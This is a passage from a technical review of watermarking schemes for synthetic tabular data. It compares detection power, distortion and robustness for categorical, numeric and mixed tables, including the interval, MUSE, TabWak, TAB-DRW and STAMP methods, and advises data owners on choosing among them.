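In n rows, the expected excess is n p_w (1 − 1/K) matches. The standard deviation of the count in an unmarked table is √(n (1/K)(1 − 1/K)). Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives

z ≈ p_w √(n(K − 1)).

With p_w = 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results are:

| K | z with 1,000 rows | Power with 1,000 rows | Rows for 90% power | Average distortion | z with 1,000 rows if distortion is 0.025 |
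|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 23% | 5,200 | 0.025 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 65% | 1,800 | 0.038 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.1 | above 99% | 420 | 0.047 | 3.3 |

Detection power rises with the number of categories, K, in the marked columns. The key picks out one of the K values, so unmarked rows match it by chance less often as K grows. Vocabulary size has little effect on a green-list watermark. The loss of power that Gu and colleagues feared therefore comes from their detector and doesn't apply to every watermark in a large categorical table.

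Part of the gain comes from greater distortion, since fewer entries already have their keyed value when K is larger. The last column of the table shows the results when p_w is lowered as K grows to correct for this. The gain from K = 2 to K = 4 then almost disappears, but K = 16 still gives twice the z-score of K = 2.

A watermark is hard to detect in a yes/no column because half of the entries match it by chance. *Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* describes a related problem. When marking leaves an entry unchanged, its value doesn't show whether it was marked. The paper's scheme converts categories to continuous numbers before marking them and releases the numbers unrounded, because they carry more information about the key. A buyer can round them back to categories, but rounding leaves less evidence for detection.

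Canonne's survey also includes a test that shows how much the key helps. An analyst without the key picks a random half of the categories and counts the rows that fall in it. If the distribution has changed by ε, the share of rows in that half typically changes by only about ε/√k, so the analyst needs about k/ε² rows. With the key, the analyst can identify the combinations that the mark made more common, and their share rises by the full ε. The number of rows needed then scales with 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05, regardless of the support size.

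Detection by counting matches predates Gu and colleagues' scheme. In *Rights Protection for Categorical Data*, Sion, Atallah and Prabhakar (2007) hid a message in the association between a table's ID column and a categorical column. Their detector didn't need the original data, and when 80% of the data was lost, only about a quarter of the message was wrong. But the scheme depends on the IDs, which a retrained generator would not reproduce.

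Several newer schemes average a keyed score over rows instead of counting exact matches. *MUSE* (2025) draws several candidates for each row and keeps the one with the highest score. The detector in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* also averages row scores and uses simulation to find their mean and spread in unmarked tables. On four datasets, its z-scores were 2.2 to 2.3 times as high with 5,000 rows as with 1,000, close to the factor of √5 (about 2.24) that the square-root rule predicts.

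### When the chance rate isn't 1/K

The formula for z uses a match probability of 1/K for unmarked rows, which is correct on average over keys but can be badly wrong for a single key. In the earlier example with three levels of insurance and four groups of customers, 20% of unmarked rows already had their keyed value, compared with 1/K = 33%. Marking with p_w = 0.1 raised the share to 28%. An owner who expected 33% would conclude that the marked table matched the key less often than chance. An owner who used the correct rate of 20% would expect 200 matches in a 1,000-row table and find 280, which gives a z-score of 6.3.

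The error arises because the key fixes only four values, one for each group, however many rows the table has. Over all keys, the chance rate has a standard deviation of at most

√( (1/K)(1 − 1/K) Σ P(x)² ),

where P(x) is the share of rows in group x. Dividing the rise that the mark causes, p_w(1 − 1/K), by this value gives the earlier formula for z with 1/ΣP(x)² in place of n. That quantity is the effective number of groups. It equals the actual number when all groups are the same size and is smaller otherwise. The 36 uneven groups in Gu and colleagues' first simulation count as only about eight. The chance rate there varies from key to key with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is as much as a watermark with p_w = 0.05 adds.

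With hundreds of effective groups, the owner can estimate the rate of chance matches by counting the suspicious table's matches under many other keys. If there are only a few groups, those counts vary too much for a weak mark to stand out, so the owner must calibrate the true key on unmarked tables, as with the distance test.

Tests on other media also depend on knowing the chance rate. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, covers tests that count how many decoded bits match an expected message. Its binomial false-positive rates hold only if unmarked content decodes to bits that are independent of that message. Confirming a low rate by observation alone takes a lot of data, since even with no false alarms, the benchmark's upper bound on the rate falls below 1 in 1,000 only after 3,688 independent trials.

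### The sparse-column method

Gu and colleagues' own solution to the growing number of categories is to use fewer columns in each row. Their sparse-column method works in these steps:

1. The owner divides the columns into three sets, tX, tY and Z. Z holds important columns that a buyer is unlikely to alter and that are closely related to the others.
2. For each row, the software hashes the Z values with one secret to choose a few columns from tX, and with a second secret to choose a few from tY.
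3. It combines the chosen columns with Z into a smaller table.
4. It marks the smaller table in the usual way with a third secret, and the detector later repeats the same selection.

Suppose a table has nine columns with four categories each, with one column in Z and four in each of the other sets. The full table has 4⁹ = 262,144 possible rows, far too many to estimate from 10,000 rows of data. If the software chooses one column from tX and one from tY, the smaller table, which includes the column in Z, has 4³ = 64 combinations, and the estimation error falls to about 0.03.

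This helps a detector that estimates the whole distribution but weakens one that counts matches. If the owner marked all four tY columns together, K would be 256, and 1,000 rows with p_w = 0.05 would give a z-score of about 25. With one column marked per row, K is 4 and the z-score is 2.7. Marking one column causes less distortion, but even at equal distortion its z-score would be about one-seventh as large.

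The method also depends heavily on Z. If a buyer changes a row's Z values, the detector will usually check the wrong columns or test for the wrong value, so the row adds no evidence beyond chance. Overwriting a single tY column can also produce impossible combinations with the others.

In return, the mark can survive the deletion of a column. If a buyer drops one of the four tX columns, the owner loses the mark only in the rows that used it, perhaps a quarter of the table. With the ordinary method, the owner could not recompute any keyed value without the missing column. Gu and colleagues report no experiment with the sparse-column method, so its real detection rate is unknown. An owner who can count matches has little reason to use this method except to protect against deleted columns.

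### Choosing columns, categories and rows

For an owner who plans to count matches, the choices come in this order:

1. Choose the columns to mark. They should be columns that a buyer would want to keep, but whose exact links with the rest of the table matter least to honest buyers. Columns that must obey a common rule belong on the same side of the split. Between 4 and 16 combinations is a reasonable range, because matches are too common with fewer and many combinations are likely to be rare with more. The owner should keep p_w low, since no change to a category is small. When Xia and colleagues tested TabularMark, a scheme that alters selected cells, errors in query answers rose by 0.030 to 0.045 on a dataset where it marked categorical columns. On another large dataset, where it marked numeric columns, they rose by about 0.010.

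2. Merge rare categories. Uniform replacement multiplies the share p of a category by 1 − p_w + p_w/(Kp), averaged over keys. With p_w = 0.05 and K = 16, a category that makes up 0.1% of the rows would become about four times as common. The owner can avoid this by grouping rare categories into a class such as "other" and letting the key select the class. The software then draws a category from that class in the usual proportions, so the released table keeps all its categories. Merging is even more important for tests on the full distribution. Radavičius and Samusenko (2011), in *Profile Statistics for Sparse Contingency Tables under Poisson Sampling*, give conditions under which the classical likelihood-ratio test is inconsistent for very sparse tables, meaning that more data need not bring its power close to 100%.

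3. Choose the columns to hash. More columns produce more groups and a steadier chance rate, but a change to any of them spoils the keyed value for that row. Very small groups are also a poor choice if the owner expects a buyer to train a new generator. With 10,000 rows in 1,000 groups and p_w = 0.05, the average group has only half an overwritten row, so a generator would probably smooth the mark away. Against plain copying, hundreds of effective groups are better.

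4. Measure the chance rate c. The owner generates unmarked tables and counts matches under the key that will mark the released table. Repeating the count under other keys shows how far the rate depends on the key.

5. Calculate the number of rows. Let z₀ be the z-score for the permitted false-positive rate, z₁ the one for the desired power, and q = c + p_w(1 − c) the match rate after marking. The table needs about

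 n = [ (z₀√(c(1 − c)) + z₁√(q(1 − q))) / (p_w(1 − c)) ]²

 rows. With eight combinations, c = 1/8 and p_w = 0.05, a power of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,500 rows. An owner who tests the keys of 100 buyers should divide the permitted rate by 100, which raises the number to about 2,200.

6. Allow for damage. If the owner wants to recognise a copy that contains only a fifth of the rows, the released table needs five times as many, or about 11,000 in the example with 100 buyers. If unrelated rows make up a third of the suspicious table, the excess match rate falls by a third, so the suspicious table must have 2.25 times as many rows for the same power. When the table can't be that large, the owner has to raise p_w. Halving the number of rows requires a p_w about 1.4 times as high, and the distortion rises by the same factor.

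## Choosing a watermark for numeric and mixed tables

Numeric columns can carry a strong watermark with little distortion, as long as nobody rounds the values. A salary of 41,200.37, for example, can match the key after changing by a few cents. Changing a category from "full cover" to "none" to match the key makes the entry wrong. Tables that mix numbers with categories therefore need other methods, most of which work on whole rows or on the generator.

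### Moving numbers into favoured intervals

The interval scheme of He and colleagues moves the decimal part of each number into the nearest interval on a green list. Their worked example has ten intervals of width 0.1, five of them green. The value 0.21 is not in a green interval, and the nearest one runs from 0.3 to 0.4, so the software replaces 0.21 with a random number from that interval, such as 0.31.

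The researchers marked tables from TabDDPM, a published generator, after scaling each column to a standard deviation of 1. The Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked tables was at most 0.0005 on six datasets. The distance between the generated tables and the real data was roughly 50 to 160 times as large. Prediction models trained on the marked tables mostly scored about the same as those trained on unmarked tables. Across three generators, the largest drop in F1 or R² was from 0.575 to 0.554.

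Every value in a marked column is green. The chance that fourteen unmarked values are all green is about 1 in 16,384, so fourteen intact rows of a single column are enough to detect the mark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. To test a whole table, He and colleagues compute a z-score for each column, square the scores and add them. In an unmarked table, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per column.

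Ngo and colleagues pair columns instead of intervals. They leave one column of each pair, the key column, unchanged. They find the interval that contains each key column value, hash the list of interval centres, and use the hash to colour the intervals of the other column red or green with equal probability. They then move every value in a red interval of that column to the nearest green interval.

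On average, a cell moves by about 0.6 of an interval width. With 1,000 intervals, 10,000 rows and five column pairs, the limit given earlier implies with 95% confidence that the largest change is at most about 1% of the range. With intervals of the same width, He and colleagues' scheme never moves a value by more than 0.002.

In return, the paired scheme is harder to forge. Ngo and colleagues took an unmarked table and replaced its decimals with the closest ones in a marked table. The scheme by He and colleagues uses one green list for all columns, and its detector flagged the forged table once about 60% of it had new decimals. The paired scheme's detector never flagged it. A forger who copied decimals only within the same column would probably do better against the paired scheme, at least if the owner stores the colours.

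The owner needs to store the colours, or the seeds that produce them, because the printed algorithm hashes the entire key column and deleting a single row would otherwise change every colour. The detection rule is also fragile. It flags a table only if every marked column passes its own test, so a buyer could defeat it by scrambling one marked column. Adding up the green counts of all columns would avoid this.

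### Interval width and rounding

Narrow intervals keep the data accurate, but they make the mark easy to lose. Suppose the intervals are 0.001 wide and a buyer truncates every number to two decimals. Both 0.374 and 0.378 become 0.37, whatever colour their intervals were. Only 100 of the 1,000 intervals still contain any values, and about half of those are green, so the mark is practically gone. With intervals 0.01 wide, the same truncation would leave every value in its interval, but marking would move values ten times as far.

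Ngo and colleagues give a formula for the probability that shortening a value moves it out of its interval. This probability rises with the number of intervals. The formula treats the two-decimal numbers as randomly placed, so it overestimates the probability when the intervals line up with them. For 100 intervals and two decimals, it gives 37%, but the true probability is zero.

An owner can use this alignment by first deciding on the coarsest rounding that a buyer would accept, say whole dollars for salaries. The intervals should then be at least one dollar wide and centred on whole dollars, so that rounding to the nearest dollar leaves each salary in its interval. With He and colleagues' scheme, no salary would move by more than two dollars.

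*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* tested the interval scheme on tables with 5,000 rows. Cutting decimals reduced its z-score from 172 to 15 on Magic, a dataset of telescope measurements, but had no effect on Adult, a census dataset. Gaussian noise reduced the score to almost zero on all five datasets, whereas He et al. had reported that their mark survived noise in 95% of the cells. The two results are compatible if the later test added noise to every numeric cell, because leaving even 5% of cells untouched can keep the mark detectable. In a table with 5,000 rows and 100 columns, those cells raise the expected share of green cells in each column to 0.525. That gives a z-score of about 3.5 per column, and the combined evidence from 100 columns is overwhelming.

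### Columns with few distinct values

The interval test assumes that about half of an unmarked column is green. He et al. prove this for smooth distributions and very narrow intervals, where two neighbouring intervals contain nearly the same number of values. The assumption fails for whole numbers because their decimal part is always zero, so an unmarked column of ages is either entirely green or entirely red. The chi-squared test treats too many green values the same as too few, so it would flag the column under every key.

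Rescaling the column first spreads the ages over more intervals but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 70 equally common ages, each in its own interval. The green share of the unmarked column varies between keys with a standard deviation of 0.5 / √70, or 0.06. In a table with 10,000 rows, a deviation of that size gives a z-score of 12. For n rows and K equally common values, the typical z-score of an unmarked column is √(n/K), so false alarms become more likely as the table grows.

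Ngo and colleagues prove that a value is green with probability one half whatever its distribution, but their proof averages over all ways of colouring the intervals. An owner's key fixes one colouring for all rows, so the probability under that key can differ from one half. The same problem affects the hashed categorical columns described earlier.

He et al. deal with this by leaving out unsuitable columns. They assign green intervals to each column 45 times, using nine interval widths, and drop the column if the green share of its unmarked values falls outside 0.49 to 0.51 in more than a tenth of the trials. This filter is too strict for small tables. With n rows, chance alone gives the green share a standard deviation of 0.5 / √n, so even a perfectly smooth column needs about 7,000 rows to pass reliably. An owner with fewer rows should widen the limits or calibrate the test on unmarked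 tables.

Even a well-calibrated test would be of little use for categorical columns, because a category can't be changed slightly. Ngo and colleagues take the continuous columns out of a mixed table, watermark them and put them back, so every categorical entry stays correct. This is often enough for an owner whose table has a few smooth numeric columns.

### Methods for mixed tables

The scheme in *MUSE* chooses among several candidates for each row instead of editing cells. A keyed hash of a few columns gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. With two candidates, the released row scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so the share of rows scoring 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Detecting the watermark with 90% power at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 90 rows, or about 25 with four candidates.

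The generator produced every released row, but the selection changes how common each kind of row is. With two candidates, rows with a score of 1 become one and a half times as common and the others half as common. If the hashed columns contain many distinct values, the rows that score 1 are scattered throughout the table and the statistics a buyer computes hardly change. If they contain only a few distinct values, some large groups grow or shrink noticeably.

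MUSE can leave a row unmarked if its hashed values have already occurred, which brings the scheme close to preserving the distribution on average over keys. In tests with 100-row tables based on Adult, this option raised the score in a classifier two-sample test from 0.88 to 0.94 but lowered the z-score from 7.3 to 4.8. Hashing seven columns instead of three improved both, to 0.995 and 8.7. MUSE still recommends three, because a buyer who deletes or edits any hashed column spoils the row's score.

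The method chooses each row from at least two candidates, which gives large tables a much stronger mark than detection requires. An owner with 10,000 rows could apply this selection to only a tenth of them and still expect a z-score of 5. If enough finished rows are available, the owner doesn't need the generator, because the published algorithm splits an existing table into groups and keeps one row from each. This discards at least half the table.

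*TabWak* watermarks tables made by a diffusion model, which produces each row by turning random noise into data step by step. It marks the noise by copying part of it and using the key to shuffle the positions. The marked noise stays close to the normal distribution that the model is designed to take as input, so the rows should be close to ordinary output. The owner can detect the mark only by running the whole model backwards to recover the noise.

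That reversal is difficult for tables. The MUSE paper tested TabWak on 100 marked tables of 100 rows each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was 100% when only the diffusion steps had to be reversed and the correct intermediate values were supplied for everything else. It fell to 24% when the test also required reversing the decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into table entries, and to 7% when it required reversing the final rescaling of the columns as well. TabWak's software avoids reversing the rescaling by storing the original data, which an owner can do but an outside auditor usually can't.

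TAB-DRW, the scheme in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data*, edits a finished table in these steps:

1. The software rescales every column to a roughly normal shape.
2. It applies a Fourier transform to each row, which rewrites the row's values as a sum of waves. Each wave has a number called its imaginary part, which can be positive or negative.
3. It adds up a secret selection of columns, ranks the rows by this sum, and uses the rank to assign each row a pattern of plus and minus signs.
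4. Among the smaller half of a row's imaginary parts, it reverses and halves those with the wrong sign. A value of 0.3 becomes −0.15.
5. It reverses the first two steps and rounds each categorical entry to the nearest valid category.

The detector counts how many signs match the pattern. Small edits barely change a row's rank, so the pattern usually survives them, but a detector can't compute the ranks from only a few rows.

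Rounding returns most categories to their original values. In each of three 5,000-row tables based on Adult, the recorded gender changed for 26 to 33 people. The researchers consider this harmless, partly because nearly half of these people had an original gender value that didn't fit the pattern of their other attributes. But changing such values makes unusual people look typical, which could strengthen the associations with gender that an analyst wants to measure. Only about 0.6% of rows changed, so the effect would be small in most tables.

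Two schemes mentioned earlier have narrower uses. TabularMark's detector needs the original table to work out how the selected cells changed. TableMark, by Xia and colleagues, changes the row counts in the way that keeps the table as useful as possible under a constraint. It suits an owner who wants each copy to carry a message, such as a buyer's number.

### STAMP and unrounded categories

*Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* presents STAMP, a scheme that preserves the distribution as the table grows. Suppose a salary is at the 30th percentile of its column. The software adds a random number, say 0.9, to 0.3 to get 1.2. At the usual noise level, 1.2 is at the 74th percentile of the distribution of such sums, so the software releases the salary at the 74th percentile of the original column. The random numbers, one for every cell, are the secret key.

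The salaries keep their overall distribution, but each individual salary changes a great deal. By the paper's own formulas, the correlation between old and new percentiles is only about 0.24 when the noise scale, b, is 1, and below 0.02 at b = 16, which the researchers used to detect single rows. The paper nevertheless describes marked values as highly similar to the originals.

For the remaining columns, STAMP finds the existing row that best matches the values already released and picks a value at or just below the one in that row. Most marked rows are therefore close to copies of existing rows. This is harmless if the original table is synthetic, but the scheme can't be counted on to protect privacy if the table contains real personal records. The paper suggests adding privacy protection as an extension.

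To test a value, the detector reverses the calculation and subtracts each stored random number in turn. It flags the value if any result lies between 0 and 1, as a true percentile must. This never misses an unaltered marked value, but it can easily flag unmarked ones. With b = 1 and 500 stored numbers, nearly 200 of them would give such a result for an unmarked value at the median. The rule as printed would therefore flag that value almost every time, yet the paper reports no false alarms in 500 trials on single values from continuous distributions. Its results for tables with several columns are more plausible. On a health survey, the detector wrongly flagged 88% of single unmarked rows at b = 1 and 0.8% at b = 16.

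STAMP also has a problem with discrete columns, because it releases them as unrounded numbers. Before marking, it subtracts a random fraction from each whole number, so a "yes" coded as 1 might become 0.63. Rounding up turns every number between 0 and 1 back into the same "yes", so the detector can no longer identify which random number produced it. Anyone who wants a usable yes/no column will round it, so the mark is likely to disappear in normal use.

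### What the comparisons found

*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* compared TAB-DRW with four other schemes on five datasets. Every scheme used the same generator, TabSyn, and the same reversible sampling method, DDIM. The results for the Adult dataset include four fidelity scores, based on single columns, pairs of columns, a two-sample test and models trained on the table. Higher values are better throughout the results.

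| Scheme | Columns | Pairs | Two-sample | Models | z, 1,000 rows | z, 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.922 | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.824 | – | – |
| Interval scheme | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.604 | 0.821 | 7.3 | 16.5 |
| MUSE | 0.921 | 0.877 | 0.599 | 0.823 | 6.7 | 14.8 |
| TabWak, improved version | 0.912 | 0.863 | 0.604 | 0.793 | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| TabularMark | 0.922 | 0.872 | 0.598 | 0.823 | 9.7 | 22.5 |
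| TAB-DRW | 0.915 | 0.864 | 0.604 | 0.816 | 12.8 | 29.6 |

TAB-DRW had the strongest signal on this mixed table. With 1,000 rows and a threshold of z = 6, which gives a false-positive rate of about one in a billion, TAB-DRW detected every marked table and the other schemes detected between 78% and 91%. The schemes would have looked much more alike at a more usual threshold. The fidelity scores are less informative because the generator's own errors dominate them.

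The ranking also depends on the columns. On Magic and Drybean, which are mostly numeric, the interval scheme had z-scores of 77 and 55 with 1,000 rows, compared with 27 and 38 for TAB-DRW. MUSE should reach a z-score of about 15.8 with two candidates and 1,000 rows, and it did on Magic. Its z-score was lower on Adult, probably because that dataset has many repeated values, which often give both candidates the same score.

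The ICLR 2026 version of *MUSE* claims to reduce distortion by 84% to 88% compared with the best competing schemes, while detecting every marked table at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The 2025 version made a similar claim and reported two-sample scores on Adult of 0.996 without a watermark, 0.883 with MUSE and 0.769 with TabWak. But TabWak requires DDIM sampling, which seems to produce less faithful rows even without a mark. In the table above, where every scheme used DDIM, TabWak lost only 0.01 on single columns. Much of the claimed reduction may therefore come from the sampling method, though an owner who chose TabWak would still have to accept the loss from DDIM.

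With only five green intervals, the interval scheme scored 0.978 in the same two-sample test, better than MUSE, and its marked tables were just as easy to detect. The researchers call five the original setting, but it comes from a worked example by He and colleagues, whose experiments used at least 1,000. With five, a value can move by up to a fifth of a unit. This may be part of the reason that, on an air-quality dataset, models trained on the interval scheme's tables had a much larger error than those trained on MUSE's.

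In most of their tests, the STAMP researchers trained the generators for the competing schemes for only ten epochs, or passes through the data, but they used 1,000 epochs for a bank marketing dataset. On that dataset, with 500 rows, they detected all tables marked with STAMP or MUSE, 59% of those marked with TabWak and 40% of those marked with TAB-DRW. The error in regression coefficients was 9.2 for STAMP, 4.4 for MUSE, 3.5 for TabWak and 16.6 for TAB-DRW. STAMP was at a disadvantage here because it worked from samples of 2,000 rows, while the other generators learned from all 30,488.

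Each of these comparisons comes from a team that designed one of the schemes, so the most trustworthy results are those a competitor measured. In competitors' tests, MUSE was reliably detectable on complete tables (in both the TAB-DRW and STAMP tests), and the interval scheme did well on continuous columns. The evidence for TAB-DRW is mixed. In the STAMP tests on small simulated tables with mostly yes/no columns, its detector flagged 47% of unmarked tables in one setting and missed almost all marked ones in another. Such tables have few waves to mark, and rounding probably undoes many of the changes.

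### Choosing by columns, rows and access

The first constraint is usually what the owner has access to, both when marking the table and when testing a suspicious copy:

| Scheme | Needed to mark | Needed to detect | Is the distribution preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval or paired columns | Finished table | Green list or stored colours | No, but values move very little |
| MUSE | Generator or spare rows | Key and typical range of each column | Nearly, on average over keys, if repeated values stay unmarked |
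| TabWak | Diffusion generator | Key and a way to reverse the generator | Approximately |
| TAB-DRW | Finished table | Key and simulated unmarked tables | No |
| TabularMark | Finished table | Key and original table | No |
| TableMark | Generator | Key and the grouping of rows | No, the sizes of groups change |
| STAMP | Finished table | Stored random numbers and original distribution | In the limit of a large table |

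For a table with smooth numeric columns, the interval scheme is the best starting point. It works without a generator, barely reduces accuracy and can be used with very few rows. The owner should match the interval width to the rounding that buyers are likely to use, and leave out whole-number columns with few distinct values. If buyers are likely to add noise to every cell, TAB-DRW is a better choice, since its z-score stayed above 20 on all five datasets when tested with such noise.

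For a mixed table, the owner can mark only the numeric columns if some are smooth. If none are, MUSE is the safest choice for an owner with a generator or plenty of spare rows. It needs about 90 rows under good conditions and roughly 500 on a table like Adult. Hashing five to seven columns is better than hashing three unless buyers are likely to drop or edit columns. Without a generator or spare rows, TAB-DRW is the main option, and about 150 rows should be enough on a table like Adult. The owner should first check TAB-DRW's false-positive rate on unmarked tables and count how many categorical entries it changes.

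MUSE and the match-counting method from the previous section both suit a table with only categorical columns. For a table with fewer than about 20 rows, only the interval scheme and STAMP are realistic, and both need numeric columns that buyers won't round. If the main worry is that a buyer will train a new generator on the table, the scheme by Che and colleagues has the best reported results, but it also needs numeric columns.
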